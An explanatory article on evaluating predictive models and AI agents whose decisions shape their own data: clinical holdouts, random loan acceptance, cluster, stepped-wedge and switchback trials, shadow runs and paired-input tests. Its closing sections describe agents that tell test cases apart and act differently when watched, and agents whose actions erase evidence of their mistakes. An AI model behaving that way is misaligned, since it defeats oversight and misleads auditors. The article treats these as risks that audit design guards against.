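A hospital can use a holdout to retrain a model as well as to evaluate it. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how to do this and how large the holdout should be. Shortly before an update, the hospital stops calculating risk scores for a random set of patients, so doctors treat them without one. Developers fit the next version only to these patients' data, so it estimates risk under ordinary care. They can't substitute patients who had a score but went untreated, because doctors may have had good reasons not to treat them.

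The holdout must be large enough to train an accurate model, but everyone in it goes without the score. The total expected harm is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where N is the number of patients and n the number held out. The expected harm to each held-out patient is k₁, and k₂(n) is the expected harm to each of the others when their score was trained on n people. The best n makes this sum as small as possible.

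Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. For a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, one method gave a best holdout size of 10,271 (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438) out of 400,000 pregnancies, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years was almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size hardly matters. The researchers advise choosing a larger holdout when in doubt, because harm can rise faster when the group is too small than when it is too large.

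These numbers come from published statistics and synthetic data, not from a holdout that any health service has run. If the score's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of patients it was trained on, a population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large. A small hospital would therefore have to hold out a much larger share of its patients than a national health service.

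Whether a hospital may do this without asking patients is a separate question. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways of choosing the group:

| Who goes without the score | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of patients | Represents the whole population | Nobody has consented |
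| Every patient at randomly chosen hospitals | Patients at the same hospital get the same care | Care depends on where people live |
| Volunteers | Patients have consented | Volunteers may differ from everyone else |

Medical trials usually rely on equipoise, meaning that experts don't know which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues point out that this justification no longer applies once a score has been shown to help. They argue that a holdout is still justified because without one, later versions of the score become less accurate for everyone, including high-risk people whom the score would wrongly reassure.

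They find this argument persuasive for SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates the risk of an emergency admission within a year. Family doctors also consider many other things, so any harm from withholding the score is likely to be small and slow. For the Epic sepsis model, which scores patients already in hospital every 15 minutes, they call a holdout a "gross violation" of research ethics, even with consent.

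That judgement is too strong for an alert whose benefit is uncertain. Before clinicians suspected sepsis, the first version of the Epic model ranked patients little better than chance. A randomised test has also compared care with and without a sepsis warning. The objection is much more convincing once a trial has shown that an alert saves lives.

A hospital that can't withhold alerts could compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) suggest this in *DEPLOYR* for models whose advice appears only above a certain risk. The comparison assumes that patients on either side of the threshold are otherwise alike, and it measures the effect of alerts only for patients near the threshold, not for those at highest risk.

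### Random acceptance with a known probability

A lender needs outcomes for people it would normally reject. It can get these outcomes by accepting a few of those people at random and recording each applicant's probability of getting a loan.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants. It approves 6,000 in the usual way, and 5% of them default. It also approves 200, chosen at random, of the 4,000 it would normally reject, and 40 of those default. Each of the 4,000 had a one-in-20 chance of being approved, so each one approved counts as 20 applicants. The 40 defaults therefore represent 800, so about 20% of the 4,000 would default if all were approved.

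This is inverse probability weighting with a probability that the lender has set itself. The general formula for the default rate among all applicants is

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ/pᵢ,

where the sum runs over everyone who got a loan, Yᵢ is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and pᵢ is the applicant's probability of acceptance. It is 1 for the applicants approved in the usual way and 0.05 for the others, so the estimate is

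(300/1 + 40/0.05) / 10,000 = 11%.

A review of the 6,000 ordinary loans would have given 5%. Judge-leniency methods and assumed ranges can be used to estimate the missing outcomes of rejected people from existing records, but here the lender doesn't need a trend line or a guess about how risky those people are.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 random loans. The standard error of the default rate among rejected applicants is

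√(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points.

They make up 40% of all applicants, so the standard error of the overall rate is about 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 13%.

If the lender earns $500 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on a default, the 200 loans earn $80,000 and lose $200,000, for a net cost of $120,000. Halving the standard error would take 800 loans and cost $480,000. The 40 borrowers who default are also harmed, for example by a damaged credit record, while the other 160 get and repay a loan they would otherwise have been refused.

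The lender can reduce the cost by giving the riskiest applicants a lower chance of acceptance, but the chance can't be zero for anyone the estimate is meant to cover. An applicant accepted at a 1% chance also counts as 100 people, so a single default would add a percentage point to the overall rate. Accepting a larger share of applicants just below the cut-off may be more useful, since the lender is most likely to make mistakes there. If 50 of the 200 random loans went to such people and three defaulted, their default rate would be 6%, close to the 5% among approved applicants. The lender would then have reason to test more of them, but not yet to lower the cut-off, because the margin of error is nearly seven points.

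The weights are correct only if the probabilities are correct. The selection that the random draw was meant to remove returns if a loan officer quietly overrules the draw for applicants who seem unreliable, or if applicants turn down the offer. The random loans must also carry the terms that the lender intends to offer in future, because a higher interest rate could cause defaults.

The same approach works for advice. Corbin and colleagues studied models that predict laboratory results so that doctors can skip unnecessary tests. When a doctor skips a test on this advice, the hospital never gets the result, and the missing results are mostly the ones that were easiest for the model to predict.

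Suppose a model is right about 95% of 500 easy tests and 60% of 500 hard ones, or 77.5% overall. If its advice leads doctors to cancel 400 of the easy tests, the model is right about only 395 of the remaining 600, or 66%, although it hasn't changed. The hospital could hide the model's advice for a random tenth of orders and score the model on those alone. With 50 easy and 50 hard tests in that tenth, the model would again score about 77.5%. Corbin and colleagues built this kind of randomisation into their software but didn't use it in their published test.

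### Randomising whole regions or periods

A comparison between individuals fails if the system also affects people in the holdout. When a navigation app sends hundreds of cars down a country lane, drivers without the app sit in the same jam. Both groups may take 40 minutes, so comparing their travel times would suggest that the app had no effect.

The operator can instead randomise units large enough to contain most of the effect, such as whole towns or medical practices. This design, called cluster randomisation, estimates the effect of giving the system to a whole town, which is usually what a city or company needs to know.

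It also requires more data, because people in the same town tend to have similar outcomes. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. With 100 support problems per town and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 3. The 770 problems per group become roughly 2,300, or 23 towns per group. Adding more problems from the same towns helps much less than adding towns.

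*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* reports a trial of this kind in Wales. The tool, PRISM, estimated each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission so that family doctors could give extra care to those at highest risk. According to the protocol, *Predictive risk stratification model*, all practices began without the tool, then received it in random order. This stepped-wedge design suits a service that intends to give everyone the system eventually.

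The trial covered 32 practices and 230,099 people. The tool was meant to help keep people out of hospital, but the use of health services went up:

| Outcome | Change with the tool |
|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | +1% |
| Emergency department visits | +3% |
| Outpatient visits | +5% |
| Time in hospital | +3% |
| Cost to the health service | +£76 per person (95% confidence interval £46 to £106) |

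A review of the tool's accuracy could not have revealed this, because a tool can predict admissions well without preventing any. More care isn't necessarily a worse result, since doctors may have discovered illnesses that needed treatment. But the result weakens an assumption behind the ethics of holdouts, made by Chislett and colleagues, that patients generally benefit from a more accurate score. The Welsh patients whose doctors had to wait for the tool had slightly fewer emergency admissions.

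In a stepped-wedge trial, most data without the system come from early months and most data with it from later ones, so researchers have to separate the system's effect from other changes over time. Around the time of the PRISM trial, the Welsh health service began paying practices to focus on high-risk patients, so practices still waiting for PRISM may also have changed their care. Practices received training and support along with the software, so the trial measured the combined effect of all three. Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2025) note in *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* that tools like PRISM are now widespread but their impact is still poorly understood.

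If there are too few regions to randomise, an operator can randomise time periods instead, switching the system on and off in the same region. This switchback design compares each region with itself, which removes the effect of lasting differences between regions, but it assumes that each period's effects end before the next one begins.

Suppose a navigation app adds 10 minutes to the average trip while it is on, and the leftover congestion adds another 4 minutes in the following period. If the app were always on, it would add 14 minutes. The results of a switchback test depend on how the operator orders and compares the periods:

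| Comparison | Average delay, app on | Average delay, app off | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Random order, all periods | 12 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Random order, only periods that follow one of the same kind | 14 minutes | 0 minutes | 14 minutes |

Strictly alternating periods with and without the app produces an estimate of less than half the true effect, because every period without the app starts with a jam left over from the one before. Only the last comparison is correct, and it uses half of the data. Longer periods also help, as does discarding the first part of each one, if the carry-over is short.

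A traffic jam may clear in an hour, but people can keep following accounts for months or years after a feed recommends them, so no practical gap between periods would be long enough for that effect to fade. The Los Angeles patrol trial had a similar problem, because both kinds of map drew on the same crime records.

### Shadow runs and frozen references

A shadow run is a period in which a model makes predictions on live data, but nobody sees or acts on them. It measures how well the model works before the model can influence outcomes.

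Corbin and colleagues ran 12 models this way at Stanford Health Care between 11 January and 15 February 2023. Whenever a clinician signed an order for certain laboratory tests, a model predicted whether the result would be abnormal, and the software stored the prediction without displaying it. The researchers then compared the models' AUROC with the figures from the usual test on past records. It was lower in the shadow run for all 12 models, by 1 to 8 percentage points and about 5 on average:

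| Test result predicted | AUROC on past records | AUROC in the shadow run |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| White blood cells | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Since nobody acted on the predictions, the models' own influence can't explain the drop. Corbin and colleagues suggest that patients or practice had changed since the training data ended in 2021, that some information in the research database wasn't available at the moment of prediction, and that some data didn't match between the two systems. The cloud computing cost less than $300, though staff time would have cost far more. Corbin and colleagues recommend using the results of a shadow run to decide whether to deploy a model.

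But a good result in a shadow run doesn't show what will happen once doctors see the predictions. The cancer model that led a hospital to withhold useful radiotherapy would have passed, because its predictions were accurate until doctors acted on them. A shadow run is also less reliable for a replacement model. If the old sepsis model is still sending alerts, the new one is scored on patients whose treatment those alerts have changed.

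After launch, an operator can keep a frozen reference, which is a copy of something from an earlier date that stays the same while everything else changes. The support company could keep a copy of its March agent, including the agent's memory at that time, and have it answer September's requests without sending the answers to customers. Suppose that the agent scored 80% in March and that in September the live version scores 89% while the March copy scores 87% on the same requests. The rise then divides into

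(87 − 80) + (89 − 87) = 7 + 2 percentage points.

Seven points come from a change in the requests and two from improvements to the agent. This split assumes graders can judge the copy's answers without seeing how a customer would have reacted.

Regrading a fixed set of old answers can show whether the graders' standard has changed. If graders passed 80% of a sample of answers in March and pass 86% of the same answers in September, mixed in with new ones, their standard has become more lenient by six points. The graders must not see the answers' dates, or they may deliberately grade old ones differently. The comparison can't show whether the March or September standard is better.

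Frozen test requests can also lose their value if developers train on them or an agent stores them in its memory. Even a set protected from both can't show why some customers have stopped writing in.

### Paired-input tests of agents

A developer can run the same AI agent twice from the same state, changing one thing about its input, to test how strongly it would respond if its search results or stored notes became one-sided. Doctors can't make the same comparison, because they can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

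Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, used mirrored sets of short documents about remote work. An agent read five documents in favour of working in an office and then made six decisions, for example about hiring or where staff should work. In a separate run, it read five in favour of remote work, matched for how extreme and how heated they were. Each decision had three options, scored 0 for the office, 1 for a mixture and 2 for remote work. The effect of the documents is

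Δ = average of (score after office documents − score after remote documents).

An effect of −1 means the choice of documents moved the decision one whole option in the direction the documents favoured, and zero means it made no difference on average.

Usman examined whether this short test could predict how agents respond to 35 documents that favour one side and 10 that are neutral. He froze the method in advance and tried it on three families of openly available models that had not been used to develop it, which gave 18 combinations of model and decision. The predictions had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.44 for always predicting no effect. In a separate experiment, changing only the order of the documents made no significant difference, so the cause was which documents the agents saw.

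As a yes-or-no test, the method was less reliable. Usman counted an effect of at least 0.20 in either direction as material:

| | Material effect with 45 documents | No material effect |
|---|---|---|
| Short test raised a flag | 9 | 0 |
| Short test raised no flag | 4 | 5 |

All nine flags were correct by this definition, but the short test missed four of the 13 material effects. It also got the direction of one flagged effect wrong, measuring +0.20 from five documents when the effect from 45 was −0.30. Usman therefore recommends full tests of a sample of the combinations that pass as well as those that fail.

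Three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, based on GPT-5.6 models, responded much less to the 45 documents. None of their 18 effects was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But the largest was −0.40, and with only 20 pairs of runs per decision, the results don't prove that these agents resist one-sided evidence. The method also may not transfer to other subjects, because an AI model wrote all the documents and they were all about remote work.

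Adding a warning that the documents might be one-sided made almost no difference on average. To limit the effect, an operator would probably have to change how the system selects documents.

A paired-input test measures only how the agent's input affects its decisions, which is one part of a feedback loop. To find out whether those decisions would make the next day's input more one-sided, a developer would have to run two copies of the agent for longer, each with its own memory and files. Even then, customers and colleagues in a test environment wouldn't respond as real ones do.

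### What randomisation cannot fix

An AI system can affect the holdout group through workers who serve both groups. In the Alibaba experiment, workers with an AI agent gave more attention to the chats they still handled themselves, which helped those customers. If Alibaba had randomised chats instead of workers, the same workers would have handled both groups, and the chats without the agent would have benefited too, making the agent look worse than it was. Randomising workers counted this benefit as an effect of the agent, but a customer who had a bad experience with the agent could still warn a friend in the other group.

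A test must run long enough to detect slow effects. The support agent and the staff both resolve 80% of problems at launch, but the agent's resolution rate then falls by about one point a month, so the gap averages 1.5 points over the first four months. If the company holds out a tenth of its customers to be served by staff, it will have compared 400 problems with 3,600 by the end of that period, which is enough to detect a gap of six points but not one of 1.5. The company might then end the holdout because it had found no significant harm.

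Detecting rare harms requires impractically large groups. Suppose a chatbot doubles the risk of a serious crisis from one in 10,000 users to two in 10,000. The sample-size formula gives about 235,000 users per group. A large platform has that many, but a hospital or a small company doesn't. Investigating individual cases may reveal such a harm sooner than comparing group averages, although a single case rarely proves that the chatbot caused it.

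People usually know which group they are in. Support staff who fear that the agent will replace them may work harder during the test, which would raise the holdout's success rate above its normal level. An AI agent may also be able to tell which tickets are in the test, for instance if they carry a special label, and training could then reward it for behaving differently when the label is present. In one experiment with simulated users, a chatbot learned to behave differently according to a user's favourite colour. Hiding the assignment process and any labels from the agent reduces this risk.

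Even with perfect random assignment, a comparison can mislead if evidence of mistakes is lost. Suppose staff mishandle 3% of cases and an agent mishandles 5%, but the agent's actions erase the evidence of half its mistakes. The records show error rates of 3% for staff and 2.5% for the agent, so the agent appears safer.

In Gans and Holden's theory, too, infrequent random audits are justified only if the evidence survives and the agent can't find out in advance what the auditor will check. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, suggests keeping logs where the agent has no permission to change them, but adds that the theory doesn't prove this would make a real agent safe.

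*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires evidence that rules out actions missing from the log to support a claim that an agent never acted without permission. This could be a record kept by somebody other than the agent and the team that runs it. For example, an agent's log might list 40 emails with attachments, all approved by a user. If the company's mail server recorded 43, three still need an explanation. The approval must also cover the right recipient and file, so a note that the user clicked "confirm" isn't enough.

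According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), an auditor has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted. If required information is missing, the auditor should conclude that the question can't be decided, because counting such cases as compliant rewards poor record-keeping.

### Matching the design to the feedback loop

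The best design depends on what the system's decisions change:

| What the system changes | Suitable design | What to compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose outcomes are recorded | Random acceptance with a known probability | Weighted outcomes for everyone who applied | People who never apply |
| The outcomes themselves | A holdout group, or whole regions if people affect one another | Outcomes per person assigned | Rare harms and effects that take longer than the test |
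| The people or the inputs | A holdout of new users that starts at launch; for agents, paired inputs as well | How many people stay, what they need and how decisions change with the input | Influence from before the test, and from outside the tested group |
| The labels or the graders' standard | A frozen set of answers, graded again without dates | Old and new grades for the same answers | Whether the new standard is better |

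Many systems need more than one audit design. If a lender's charges cause defaults and its model also decides who gets a loan, the lender would have to randomise both the charges and the loan decisions, because accepting more people at random wouldn't reveal the effect of the charges. It could randomly offer some borrowers a lower charge and randomly accept some rejected applicants, recording the probability used for each decision.

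Fybish and Susnjak propose choosing the level of intervention by rating how strongly a model's predictions influence the world and how serious the consequences could be. By that standard, a film recommender for a small website might need only a frozen test set, while a model that helps decide who receives intensive care should go through a randomised trial before hospitals adopt it. Whatever the ratings, the operator has to decide before launch, because a shadow run is impossible once people act on the predictions, and a holdout that starts later consists of people the system may already have changed.
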